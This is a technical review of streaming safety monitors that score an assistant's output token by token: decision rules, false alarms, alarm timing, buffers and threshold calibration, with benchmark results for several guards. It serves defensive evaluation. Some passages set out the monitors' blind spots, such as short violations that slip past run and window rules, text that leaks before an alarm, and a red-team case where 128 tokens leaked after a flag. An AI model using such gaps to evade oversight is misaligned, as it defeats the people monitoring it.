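A scorer that runs alongside a 500-token answer produces 500 scores, which the system must turn into a single decision to stop the answer or let it continue. With the same scores, one decision rule can stop an answer at its third word while another lets it finish.

### Thresholds, runs and averages

The simplest rule stops the response at the first token whose score reaches a threshold. Fang and colleagues use this rule for NExT-Guard. However, one stray high score is enough to stop a harmless answer.

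A run rule waits for several high scores in a row. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, flags a response only after classifying two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial, a method the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls debouncing. A window rule averages the last few scores and compares the average with a threshold. According to *PGuard*, Anthropic used such a sliding average to train a later generation of its filters.

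HaloGuard 2.0 combines a single threshold with a run rule. If $p_t$ is the score at token $t$, it stops the response at

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : p_t \ge 0.975 \;\text{ or }\; \min(p_{t-1}, p_t) \ge 0.70\,\}$$

so it needs either one score of at least 0.975 or two in a row of at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues intend the first condition for short answers that comply with a harmful request straight away, and the second for answers that drift gradually into harm.

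HaloGuard itself scores general harm, but the same rule would work for a scorer trained on R2. Suppose such a scorer gives these invented prefix scores to "You can take 50 mg twice a day with water":

| Token | Score | Lower of the last two | Average of the last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.02 | | |
| can | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| take | 0.74 | 0.06 | |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | |
| mg | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
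| twice | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| a | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| day | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| with | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| water | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A single threshold of 0.70 stops the answer at "take", before it has given a dose. HaloGuard's rule doesn't stop it there, because the score of 0.74 is below 0.975 and the scores on either side are below 0.70. It stops the answer at "twice", the first point where two neighbouring scores both reach 0.70. A rule that needs three scores of 0.70 in a row, or a five-token average of 0.70, stops it at "a". A single threshold of 0.975 lets the whole answer through.

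### Short violations

Suppose the user asks "Is it 50 or 100 mg?" and the assistant replies "50". The answer breaks R2 with one token, so no rule that requires two high scores can catch it. For their English model, Lenin and colleagues therefore considered only rules that could in principle flag a harmful response of one to three tokens. They point out that rules that use long runs or window averages do well on benchmarks whose unsafe responses are long. Short harmful answers are rare in most test sets, so missing all of them hardly changes the F1. Their own multilingual model requires three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag a one- or two-token answer. Even the English rule catches "50" only if that token scores at least 0.975.

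How much a run rule misses also depends on the kind of score. A prefix score should stay high from the start of a violation to the end of the response, so a three-token rule misses only violations that begin in the last two tokens. A passage score falls as soon as the offending words end. If the assistant violates R1 by calling the user an idiot, the insult may produce only one high passage score, and a three-token rule would then miss it anywhere in the response.

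Averages are even less sensitive. If $n$ offending tokens score 1 and the surrounding tokens score 0, the average over a window of $w$ tokens is at most $n/w$. With a 20-token window and a threshold of 0.5, a violation must be at least ten tokens long to reach the threshold. The two tokens of "50 mg" raise the average to only 0.10.

HaloGuard's verdict is also latched, meaning that no later score can withdraw a flag. This suits R1 and R2, since no later sentence can take back an insult or a dose. It doesn't suit R3, because a latched rule on prefix scores could stop the assistant at "day", just before it added the line about the pharmacist. For R3 an operator could apply the rule only to the finished answer, or use a forecast instead of a prefix score.

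More elaborate rules are not necessarily better. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) compared rules that look only at the newest chunk of video with windowed rules and with cumulative rules, which add up how far each score exceeds a reference value. It tuned every rule on one part of the data and tested it on another, with the same allowance for false alarms. At an allowance of 5%, viewers' exposure ranged from 5.93 to 6.61 frames across the rules, and the differences were within the margin of error. Video chunks are much larger units than tokens, so the result may not carry over to text, but it suggests adopting a complicated rule only if it outperforms a simple threshold under equal conditions.

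### False alarms in long responses

A latched rule gives a compliant response a new chance to go wrong at every token. If each token has an independent probability $a$ of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one in $T$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-a)^T$$

With $a = 0.0001$, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1.0% for a 100-token answer, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 33% for 4,000 tokens. Limiting false alarms to 1% of 1,000-token answers would require $a$ to be about 0.00001.

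*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this effect is. The study monitored three language models for responses that get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. For comparison, it included a monitor that flagged each token at random with a probability of about 0.0001. On the Apertus model, this monitor flagged 5% of the healthy responses but 32% of the looping ones, because looping responses ran to the full 4,096 tokens. Its AUROC, the probability that a random looping response scores higher than a random healthy one, was 0.89. A scorer can therefore look good on a test set in which violating responses tend to be longer, even if its scores are unrelated to compliance.

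The scores of neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Their prefixes differ by only one token, so whatever misled the scorer at the first is usually still there at the second. Scoring heads with a memory, such as *PGuard*'s, keep the score high for even longer. Some of that persistence is correct, since harmful passages go on for many tokens, but false alarms probably come in long runs too.

False flags affect fewer responses when they come in runs. At a false-flag rate of 0.0001 per token, 1,000-token answers contain an average of 0.1 falsely flagged tokens. If the flags are independent, they affect 9.5% of answers. If they come in runs of about ten, they affect only about 1%. If every token of an affected answer is flagged, they affect 0.01%. The per-token rate is therefore a poor guide to how many users see an interrupted answer, and developers have to measure that on whole responses.

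Correlation also makes the two-in-a-row rule much less useful than it looks. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in compliant answers score at least 0.70, and leave aside HaloGuard's other threshold. For 1,000-token answers:

| | One high score needed | Two in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | Almost 100% false alarms | About 9% |
| 90% chance that a high score follows a high score | About 64% | About 60% |

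Requiring a second high score removes most false alarms when scores are independent, but when they are correlated it removes only isolated spikes, and most errors span more than one score.

In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. Lenin and colleagues attribute these to the prompt, because the response had hardly begun. Such errors do not accumulate as the response gets longer, and waiting for one more token does little to prevent them.

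Scoring several principles adds chances of error. If R1, R2 and R3 have separate scorers that each wrongly interrupt 1% of answers, together they can wrongly interrupt up to 3%. The same applies to *PGuard*'s 29 categories.

One remedy is to send flagged responses to a slower, more accurate judge. In *PGuard*'s tests, the token scorer flagged 0.215% of responses to ordinary instructions, and 0.056% were still blocked after a second model reviewed the flagged ones. The second model can't catch violations that the first one missed. But because a false alarm leads only to a review, the first threshold can be lower. In the video study, adding a second check allowed a threshold so low that the first harmful chunk crossed it, and accumulating evidence over several chunks no longer helped.

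### Measuring when the alarm comes

F1 counts an alarm on a violating response as correct wherever it occurs. De Negri and colleagues included a rule that flags only the last token of responses that reach the length limit. On Apertus it had an AUROC of 0.999, yet its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began.

To measure timing, testers need to know the onset $o$ in each violating response and the position $t^*$ of the first alarm. The main measures are:

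- **Delay after the onset:** $t^* - o$, usually given as a median. A negative delay means that the alarm came before the violation.
- **Detection within $k$ sentences:** the share of violating responses in which the first alarm comes in the sentence containing the onset or one of the next $k$.
- **Share of onsets caught:** the share of violating responses in which the first alarm comes at the onset or within a fixed number of tokens after it.
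- **False alarms at any prefix:** the share of compliant responses in which an alarm occurs at any point, even if the later scores are low.

Four invented responses, each with 20-token sentences, break R2 at token 41, the start of the third sentence. The first alarms in three of them come at tokens 6, 43 and 95, and the fourth gets none. By the usual count, the scorer caught three out of four. But only the alarm at token 43 comes in the right sentence, so detection within zero sentences is 25%, and detection within two sentences is 50%. Counting only alarms within ten tokens of the onset also gives 25%. The median delay is 2 tokens, but this leaves out the missed response and doesn't show that one alarm was 35 tokens early and another was 54 tokens late.

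The alarm at token 6 is an error for a prefix score, because nothing in the first six tokens breaks the rule, but it may be a success for a forecast. De Negri and colleagues want early warnings, so they credit a monitor for alarms raised before a loop begins, but compare them with random alarms. On Apertus, a simple probe of the model's internal states raised its first alarm before the loop in 66% of the loops it flagged, compared with 25% for random alarms. On Mistral, the median alarm of a similar probe came 108 tokens after the loop began.

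Published timing figures measure different things, so they are hard to compare. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each response because they didn't agree often enough on the exact token. The classifier's first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of 813 responses. The Qwen team removed responses that annotators disagreed on, so this figure applies to the clearer cases. When the responses included the model's reasoning, the classifier detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases.

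*PGuard* reports a similar-looking figure of 86.3%, but this is the share of detected unsafe responses that were flagged in the first tenth of their length. It excludes missed responses, and without a marked onset, an early flag could be either prompt or premature. Fang and colleagues have marked onsets, but they compare the overall distribution of alarm positions with that of the onsets. These distributions can match even if the alarms on individual responses are early or late.

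*Run One, Get Two* (2026), a paper on a lightweight checker for models that run locally, separates the main errors better. It reports the share of unsafe responses detected, the share in which the first flag falls inside the unsafe span, the median delay after that span begins, and false alarms on safe responses.

### Text the reader has already seen

If the system shows each token as soon as its score has passed, the reader has already seen everything up to $t^* - 1$ when an alarm occurs at $t^*$. In the ten-token example, HaloGuard's rule stops the answer at "twice", after the reader has seen "You can take 50 mg", so it fails to enforce R2.

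The usual solution is a buffer. If the system holds back each token until it has scored the next $B$ tokens as well, the number of tokens the reader sees from the violation is

$$\max(0,\; t^* - o - B)$$

With a two-token buffer, the reader would have seen only "You can take". Lenin and colleagues recommend a short buffer for the most serious policies, because whenever HaloGuard catches a violation, the model has already generated the text between the start of the violation and the alarm.

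At 40 tokens a second, a 20-token buffer delays the first word by half a second. After that, the text appears at its normal speed, and the held-back tokens can all appear at once when the response ends. A 200-token buffer would delay the first word by five seconds, and many answers would be complete before the reader saw anything. A scorer that outputs a score only every tenth token, as *PGuard* can, may raise an alarm up to nine tokens later, so it needs a longer buffer for the same protection.

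Applications usually send text in chunks and can't take a chunk back, so a filter has to check each chunk before sending it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) studies filters for policies that are broken when two patterns have both appeared in the text, such as a number and a unit of dose. A filter that recognises "50 mg" only after sending the chunk containing "mg" has failed. The paper also requires the filter to withhold the right chunk however the software divides the text.

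### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 can interrupt many harmless answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard called ResponseGuard by feeding it answers one sentence at a time. At that threshold, the guard interrupted 28.5% of the benign answers. The developers had chosen 0.5 to catch harm early, and they recommend a stricter threshold where false alarms matter more.

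A safer procedure is to decide first how many false alarms are acceptable. De Negri and colleagues fix this share, $\beta$, and use the lowest threshold that stays within it on a separate set of validation responses. With 1,000 compliant responses and $\beta = 1\%$, a developer would:

1. find the highest token score in each response;
2. sort these 1,000 numbers from highest to lowest;
3. set the threshold just above the eleventh, so that at most ten responses raise an alarm;
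4. keep that threshold unchanged for the final test.

This procedure accounts for both length and correlation because it counts whole responses. An operator who worries more about missed violations than interruptions could set the share of misses instead.

The result holds only for similar traffic. With $\beta = 5\%$, De Negri and colleagues' probes had false-alarm rates between 4.5% and 5.6% on new prompts from the same sources, but below 1% on prompts from other sources. Two of the three simple probes also gave far fewer early warnings on those prompts. Thresholds don't carry over between scorers either. *PGuard*'s calibrated threshold for unqualified medical advice in text responses ranges from 0.46 to 0.95 across twelve versions of the system. A score of 0.70 for "take 50 mg twice a day" would raise an alarm in some versions and not in others.

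Choosing thresholds on the test data makes a scorer look better than it is. Lenin and colleagues chose HaloGuard's thresholds, 0.975 and 0.70, by trying combinations in steps of 0.025 on the same six benchmarks they reported, which gave an average F1 of 83.6. To estimate the effect, they split each benchmark in half, chose thresholds on one half and scored the other. They did this in both directions for two random splits, and the average fell to 83.3. The drop is small, as expected when fitting two numbers to 12,347 responses, but it is larger than HaloGuard's lead over the best Qwen3Guard models for finished responses (83.63 to 83.57).

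Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark inflates a scorer's results much more, by about three points in Lenin and colleagues' measurements. Benchmarks differ in how much of their material is unsafe and in how strictly they define it, and separate thresholds can be fitted to both. In deployment, nobody knows in advance which benchmark the next question will resemble. Even a choice between two modes can inflate results, as Qwen3Guard's scores on prompts show. It has a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which doesn't. The largest model for complete texts averages 86.2 on seven English benchmarks in strict mode, but 90.0 if one picks the better mode for each benchmark, as the Qwen team did for its reported average.

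The split-half check doesn't remove a more serious problem. HaloGuard's corrective training data targeted errors on the same six benchmarks, so errors from both halves had already shaped the model's weights before the benchmarks were split. The figure of 83.3 therefore corrects only for choosing thresholds on the test data. Measuring how well HaloGuard works on unfamiliar responses would require a benchmark that played no part in its training data.

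## Which violations token scores find

Token scores work best on violations of a few words, such as an insult or a made-up name. Results vary much more for harmful instructions, where one classifier missed 7% of the harmful responses on one benchmark and 30% on another. The detectors described below for insults and invented facts mostly look for one kind of violation and give passage scores. HaloGuard 2.0, the main example for harmful instructions, gives a prefix score for harm in general.

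### Insults and slurs

Researchers have worked on something close to R1 for years. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which 91 teams tried to mark the exact characters that made an online comment toxic. The 10,629 comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting service that closed in 2017, and a majority of raters had already judged each one toxic. New raters, up to seven per comment, highlighted the words responsible. A character counted as toxic if most of that comment's new raters highlighted it.

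The winning team combined three models based on BERT and reached a character-level F1 of 70.8, averaged over the comments. Random guessing scored 12.2, but a list of words common inside the highlighted passages and rare outside them scored 65.0. Vocabulary therefore accounts for most of the best system's performance. "Stupid" and "idiot" each occur hundreds of times in the training data. A word list fails on a comment such as "liberalism is what smart looks like to stupid people", where the reference answer marks no words, presumably because the whole sentence is the insult.

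These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems would work on an assistant's answers. BERT needs the finished comment, so the winning system couldn't score a response as it is being generated. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) also points out that the competition data contain no non-toxic comments, so an F1 of 70.8 doesn't show how often a system would mark words in polite text, which is nearly all that a medical assistant writes. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), a report by one of the teams, also found errors in the labels, with some non-toxic words highlighted and some toxic words missed.

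Later datasets are broader. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had students label 11,498 messages from five earlier collections, including the competition's comments and some machine-written text. The students marked the toxic words in 5,506 messages. The median passage was one word long, but in a third of the messages they marked the entire sentence. *ToxiTrace* (2026) avoids marking passages in Chinese text by hand. It trains a classifier on whole messages, finds the words that most influence its prediction, and uses a language model to correct the boundaries.

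The best streaming result comes from *PGuard*, which reached an F1 of 0.898 on responses in 12 languages from RTP-LX, a collection of insults, slurs and identity attacks. The version that achieved this score, the highest in its comparison, has no memory of earlier tokens. On the eight main text benchmarks, it had the lowest average of the three versions built on the same model. This could be because an insult is usually recognisable from the words just written, while other kinds of harm build up over a longer passage. The F1 is for the verdict on each response, so it doesn't test whether the scorer found the right word.

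### Personal data

A scorer for a rule against disclosing personal data first has to recognise names, addresses and similar details as the model writes them. Popovič and Färber (2024) tested this step for names in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*. Their system, EMBER, attaches two small classifiers to a frozen language model. One uses the internal state at each token to predict a type, such as person or place. The other uses attention weights to decide which tokens belong to the same name.

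With GPT-2 XL as the language model, predicting types token by token gave an F1 of 71.1 on the validation part of CoNLL2003, a standard dataset. Adding the second classifier, which groups tokens into names, raised it to 90.5. On the test sets, EMBER scored 85.1 on CoNLL2003 and 79.3 on the harder Ontonotes5, compared with 94.6 and 91.9 for the best models trained specifically for the task. EMBER slowed text generation by about 1%.

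Some errors are unavoidable when tokens are labeled as they arrive. After "New York", the right label is a place, but if the text continues with "Film Festival", the whole name is an event. EMBER therefore waits one token to see whether a name has ended, and gives every token in the name the type predicted at the name's last token. A privacy filter would need at least as long a buffer.

Popovič and Färber tested whether their system recognised a name, but a name by itself discloses nothing. For example, greeting a patient by name is harmless. HaloGuard's constitution covers privacy, but Lenin and colleagues report error rates by benchmark, not by policy. They do list privacy among the areas where their first model missed subtle harm.

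### Invented names, figures and claims

Obeso and colleagues have the most thorough streaming results for a single kind of violation. Their detector scores each token on whether it is part of an invented name, date or citation. The table shows their best version for Llama-3.3-70B, which adds some trainable weights to the model. The AUROC here measures how well the detector separates invented entities from real ones.

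| Test questions | Detector's AUROC | Best AUROC from the model's uncertainty | Invented entities caught at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.905 | 0.714 | 72% |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.906 | 0.647 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.983 | 0.842 | 95% |

The medical result is encouraging because the training data had no questions from that set. The detectors also work on text from models other than the one they were trained on, with AUROC typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Training on short answers worked less well, with AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers.

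However, the 10% false-alarm rate applies to each entity. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. Obeso and colleagues also tried replacing an answer with "I don't know" as soon as a token's score crossed a threshold. Meaningfully reducing invented answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones, and they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

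Labelling errors limit what this test can show. A person who checked 50 of the language model's labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 entities are invented. At those rates, 242 of the invented entities and 111 of the real ones would be labelled as invented. A perfect detector would flag only 242 of these 353 entities, so it would appear to catch 69%. It would also flag the 58 invented entities labelled as real, giving an apparent false-alarm rate of 9%. Obeso and colleagues' detector scored about the same on long answers. Their detector is unlikely to be perfect, since it may have learned some of the labelling system's mistakes, and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than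 natural ones. But we can't tell from the test how much of the remaining error is the detector's.

Errors in entities are also easier to detect than false connections between real ones. "Marie Curie discovered penicillin" names a real person and a real drug, and only the connection is false. Obeso and colleagues name such errors as their method's main limitation. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), which replaces their linear layer with a small neural network, also concentrates on entities, because a claim often isn't complete until the sentence ends.

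In the medical example, such a detector might flag "50" if the model made up the figure. If 50 mg is the correct dose, the detector should not flag it, although the answer still breaks R2.

Under a related rule, an assistant must say only what its documents support. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) scores tokens by how strongly the retrieved documents influence them, since a supported token should depend on the documents more than an invented one does. The documents may have little direct influence on a supported token if earlier words already contain the information, so CORTEX also tracks influence that passes through those words. Finally, it smooths the scores, because unsupported tokens tend to come in runs. The method improved token-level detection on two benchmarks with three language models.

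Smoothing helps because the evidence within a run is uneven. Snel and Oh (2025) studied the model's uncertainty on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on documents. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they detected the first token of an unsupported passage with an AUROC near 0.8, but later tokens only at about chance level. The log-ratio score is also weak at "mg" in the dose example. In both cases, the first word or two make what follows predictable.

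Errors of reasoning are harder still to locate. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to mark the wrong parts of mathematical solutions. Four other language models marked errors in the training solutions, and a weighted average of their marks determined each token's label. On four test sets, the largest detector, with 8 billion parameters, had a token-level F1 between 64 and 69. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, scored between 61 and 65, while the same model without this training scored below 10.

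The test labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so these scores measure agreement with those two models. GPT-5's marks matched the combined labels with an F1 of only 84 to 88, and o3's with 79 to 86. On correct solutions, the largest detector wrongly flagged between 1% and 4% of the tokens. This error rate is acceptable for highlighting passages for a reader, but a rule that stopped at the first flagged token would probably interrupt many correct solutions.

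### Harmful instructions

Lenin and colleagues publish error rates for harmful instructions on six English benchmarks. An alarm anywhere in the response counts as a detection, so these rates don't show whether the alarm came in time.

| Benchmark | Responses | Share unsafe | Unsafe responses missed | False alarms on safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 5.4% |
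| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | 7.9% | 27.0% |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | 21.1% | 17.7% |
| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | 30.1% | 4.9% |
| All six | 12,347 | 48.5% | 19.5% | 14.3% |

HaloGuard looks like an almost ideal filter on HarmBench, but on WildGuardTest it missed about 85 of 282 harmful responses, and roughly a quarter of its alarms were false. HarmBench consists of responses to plainly harmful requests, and its safe responses are probably mostly refusals, which are easy to tell apart from compliance. WildGuardTest mixes requests that disguise their purpose with ordinary ones.

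The second phase of training affected errors differently on the two benchmarks. On WildGuardTest, it cut false alarms from 14.1% to 4.9%, while misses rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. On Aegis 2.0, misses fell from 23.9% to 7.9%, but false alarms barely changed from 27.7%. Lenin and colleagues found that the corrective examples, which reduced false alarms on the other benchmarks, didn't do so on Aegis 2.0. This could be because HaloGuard's constitution defines harm more strictly than the benchmark does, though they don't test that explanation.

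The multilingual version offers a cleaner comparison, because its benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages.

| Language | Unsafe responses missed | False alarms on safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% |
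| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% |

About 284 of the responses are unsafe in each language. The model missed around 13 of them in English and 63 in Hindi, although the content was the same. A single threshold for all languages would therefore give Hindi speakers much weaker protection and more interruptions. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors but increase the other.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance somewhat in every language, because Lenin and colleagues based some of the training examples on the model's errors on this same benchmark.

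### Errors in the benchmarks

All of these error rates are calculated as if the benchmark's labels were correct. Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and judged that 66.6% were real mistakes by the model, so by the vendor's own standard the model was right in about a third of them. They attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to policy differences between the benchmark and HaloGuard's constitution. The three shares add up to more than 100% because some errors had two causes.

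If all 3,107 errors came from the six benchmarks, that third is about 8% of the 12,347 responses. A classifier that followed HaloGuard's constitution perfectly would still disagree with the labels on at least 8% of the responses. The released version disagrees with them on about 17%, so a large part of its apparent error could come from the labels.

The audit could also make the model look better than it is. It covered only responses where the model and the label disagreed, so cases where both were wrong went undetected and count as successes. The auditors were judging their own product, too. The true error rates could be higher or lower than those in the table, and a difference of two or three points between two classifiers isn't a good reason to buy one over the other.

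HaloGuard's multilingual model missed 4.6% of the unsafe responses in PolyGuardPrompts, while its English model missed 30.1% of those in WildGuardTest. The English part of PolyGuardPrompts probably overlaps heavily with WildGuardTest, since the two test sets draw on the same collection and have nearly the same number and share of unsafe responses. Different standards of harm may explain the gap. The multilingual model was trained on data from the team that made PolyGuardPrompts, and may have learned that team's standard.

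Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the largest Qwen3Guard model for finished responses, has an F1 of 86.6 on BeaverTails in Lenin and colleagues' comparison and 86.5 in *PGuard*'s. On SafeRLHF, its F1 is 70.5 in the first comparison and 90.9 in the second, probably because they used different samples or labels. That 20-point gap is nearly twice the gain in HaloGuard's average from its second phase of training.

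### Short passages and agreed boundaries

The strongest results involve short passages. Toxic passages have a median length of one word in Atil and colleagues' data, and names and dates usually take a few tokens. Unsupported claims are longer. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) detects hallucinations token by token, and its token counts imply that hallucinated passages average 12 tokens in one small model's answers and 27 in another's. In the second set, 59% of tokens are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every token would have an F1 of 0.74. An F1 of 0.65 on mathematical errors, which are much rarer, may well reflect better detection than a higher F1 on that set.

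Short passages also help people agree on where a violation begins, though even for insults people agree only moderately. Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 on samples of up to 1,000. Atil and colleagues used a similar scale, Krippendorff's alpha, and got 0.55 for which passages were toxic and 0.56 for whether a message was toxic at all. Their annotators therefore seem to have found it about as hard to decide which words were toxic as to decide whether any were.

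For harmful instructions, annotators apparently agree less on the exact token, so the Qwen team had its annotators mark sentences. Both the Qwen team and Lenin and colleagues also set disputed responses aside. That is reasonable, but it means developers build these scorers and test their timing mainly on responses where the violation has a clear starting point, while in use the scorers also have to handle disputed ones.

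R2 should be one of the easier rules by this standard, at least for finding the dose, because "50 mg" is short and most people would mark the same two words. A scorer for doses could work much like one for names, with the operator's instructions determining whether a dose is allowed. R3 has no offending passage to mark.

None of the datasets described above marks where a response becomes unfair or stops respecting the user's autonomy, so their error rates don't measure how well token scores detect those violations. Atil and colleagues' labels include stereotypes and discriminatory language, but an assistant can treat two patients unfairly without insulting either. The closest evidence on autonomy comes from Che and Wu, whose scores did fairly well on conflicts between autonomy and other values. But Che and Wu didn't score the response token by token, so their results don't show whether a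 scorer could find the sentence where an assistant starts pressuring a patient into a decision.

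## Token, sentence or whole response

A detector can classify a response after every token, after every sentence or once the response is complete. Waiting usually makes it more accurate because it has more text to use, but the reader may see a violation before the detector flags it. In training no reader is waiting, so the choice depends more on how much text the detector needs to recognise a violation. All the detectors compared here score harm in general, not compliance with a particular principle.

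### What judging every token costs in accuracy

The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard in two versions, each in three sizes. The Gen version reads the finished response and writes out a label, while the Stream version classifies each token as it arrives. These are their average F1 scores on six English benchmarks, with controversial content counted as unsafe:

| Parameters | Gen (finished response) | Stream (every token) | Gap |
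|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 81.32 | 78.82 | 2.5 |
| 4 billion | 83.57 | 80.98 | 2.6 |
| 8 billion | 83.57 | 80.43 | 3.1 |

The gap is 0.6 to 1.6 points on BeaverTails but more than 4 points at every model size on XSTest, where most responses are safe answers to prompts that sound dangerous. On a seventh test, which includes the model's reasoning before its answer, the 4-billion-parameter Stream version beats Gen by 1.4 points.

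The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the gap to Stream's token-level head and its reliance on partial text. Partial text can't be the whole explanation, because by the last token Stream has the same text as Gen. But Stream can also raise a false alarm at any earlier token of a safe response, whereas Gen classifies the response only once. The training labels differ too. The team used Gen to judge sampled continuations and made Stream's token labels from those judgments, so Stream may have learned some of Gen's mistakes.

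Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the head more directly. They trained input and output classifiers in two forms, one with a scoring head and one that writes its verdict as the next piece of text. The written verdict was more accurate for both classifiers, and the difference was larger for the input classifier. That classifier reads the complete prompt before it decides, so missing text can't explain why its scoring head was less accurate.

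They suggest three reasons. Writing a verdict is closer to what the network learned in its original training. A head adds new parameters, which may fit the training examples too closely. The written version also gets a prompt that describes the task and the possible answers. They didn't test these reasons separately, and the third difference isn't inherent to using a head, since HaloGuard 2.0 combines a head with a paragraph of policy. Sharma and colleagues still chose the head for their output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement.

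HaloGuard 2.0's results suggest that better training can close the gap, at least on average. It averages 83.6 on the same six benchmarks, level with the larger Gen models, though those benchmarks also guided its training. Its lead or deficit varies widely by benchmark. Among the guards that Lenin and colleagues compared, it leads by 8.2 points on HarmBench and 11.2 on SafeRLHF, but trails the best guard by 8.8 points on WildGuardTest and 9.3 on XSTest.

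### What waiting costs in time and computing

Sharma and colleagues tested whether their token scorer stopped responses early enough, using 10,000 outputs from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help. The system blocked 96.7% of them. When the output classifier blocked a response, they cut it at the token where the score crossed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. It found 117 of these shortened responses still harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

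A delay of a few sentences can undo this protection. When Sharma and colleagues paid people to attack an earlier version, one participant seemed to have found a method that worked on every question, but a software error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a response.

One could run a finished-response classifier repeatedly while the answer is being written, but this soon becomes expensive. The Qwen team simulated it by giving Gen all the text so far after every 32 tokens. With $n$ chunks of equal length, the classifier reads

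$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

times as much text as the response contains. In a sample of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Sharma and colleagues found an average answer length of 607 tokens. That makes 19 chunks, so the classifier would read the answer about ten times over. The average input was far longer, at 19,323 tokens. A classifier that needs the prompt would read about 367,000 tokens of it over 19 checks, unless the software stores the earlier computation.

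Reasoning adds to the compute required. When Sharma and colleagues had a prompted output classifier reason before its verdict, it generated 250 tokens on average, whereas a scoring head generates none. Generating that many may be acceptable once per response, but hardly after every sentence.

Token scores take little compute, which also makes it practical to repair an answer partway through. The Qwen team tested this with CARE, a system that goes back a short way when its guard flags a problem and has the model try again. CARE normally uses a guard that writes its verdicts, but the team replaced it with Stream to avoid calling a full model for each check. With a 40-token buffer and at most five retries, the share of safe responses from a small chat model rose from 47.5% to 85.7% on a set of mostly harmful prompts, as judged by a larger model. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens.

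### SentGuard

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, propose a guard that gives its verdict at the end of each sentence. Their system, which came out in June 2026, works in four steps:

1. The main model writes a sentence into a hidden buffer.
2. SentGuard reads the user's prompt and the response so far, including the new sentence, and writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe".
3. The main model meanwhile continues with the next sentence.
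4. The system shows the checked sentence if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise steps in before the reader sees it.

In the main tests, "uncertain" counts as unsafe. SentGuard gives its verdict before writing a short record of its evidence, so the system can act without waiting for the full record.

The software splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, so its "sentences" average about ten tokens. It also splits at decimal points. If the medical assistant wrote "take 2.5 mg twice a day", the first piece would be "take 2." and the second "5 mg twice a day". A guard for R2 might well pass the first piece, since it contains no dose, and hold back only the second. The reader would then be told to "take 2", which could be more dangerous than the original answer.

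Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard on about 56,000 complete and partial conversations from their StreamSafe dataset. For each unsafe response, the annotations mark the first sentence that shows it is unsafe. Prefixes that end before that sentence are labeled safe, even though the response later turns harmful, and prefixes that include it are labeled unsafe. SentGuard therefore learns to score prefixes, though it expresses the score in words instead of numbers.

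On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on complete responses caught 61.3% of the unsafe ones within two sentences, and adding partial responses to the training data raised this to 88.7%. Model size made little difference on StreamSafe, where versions built on models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters all caught 89.6% to 89.8% of unsafe responses within two sentences.

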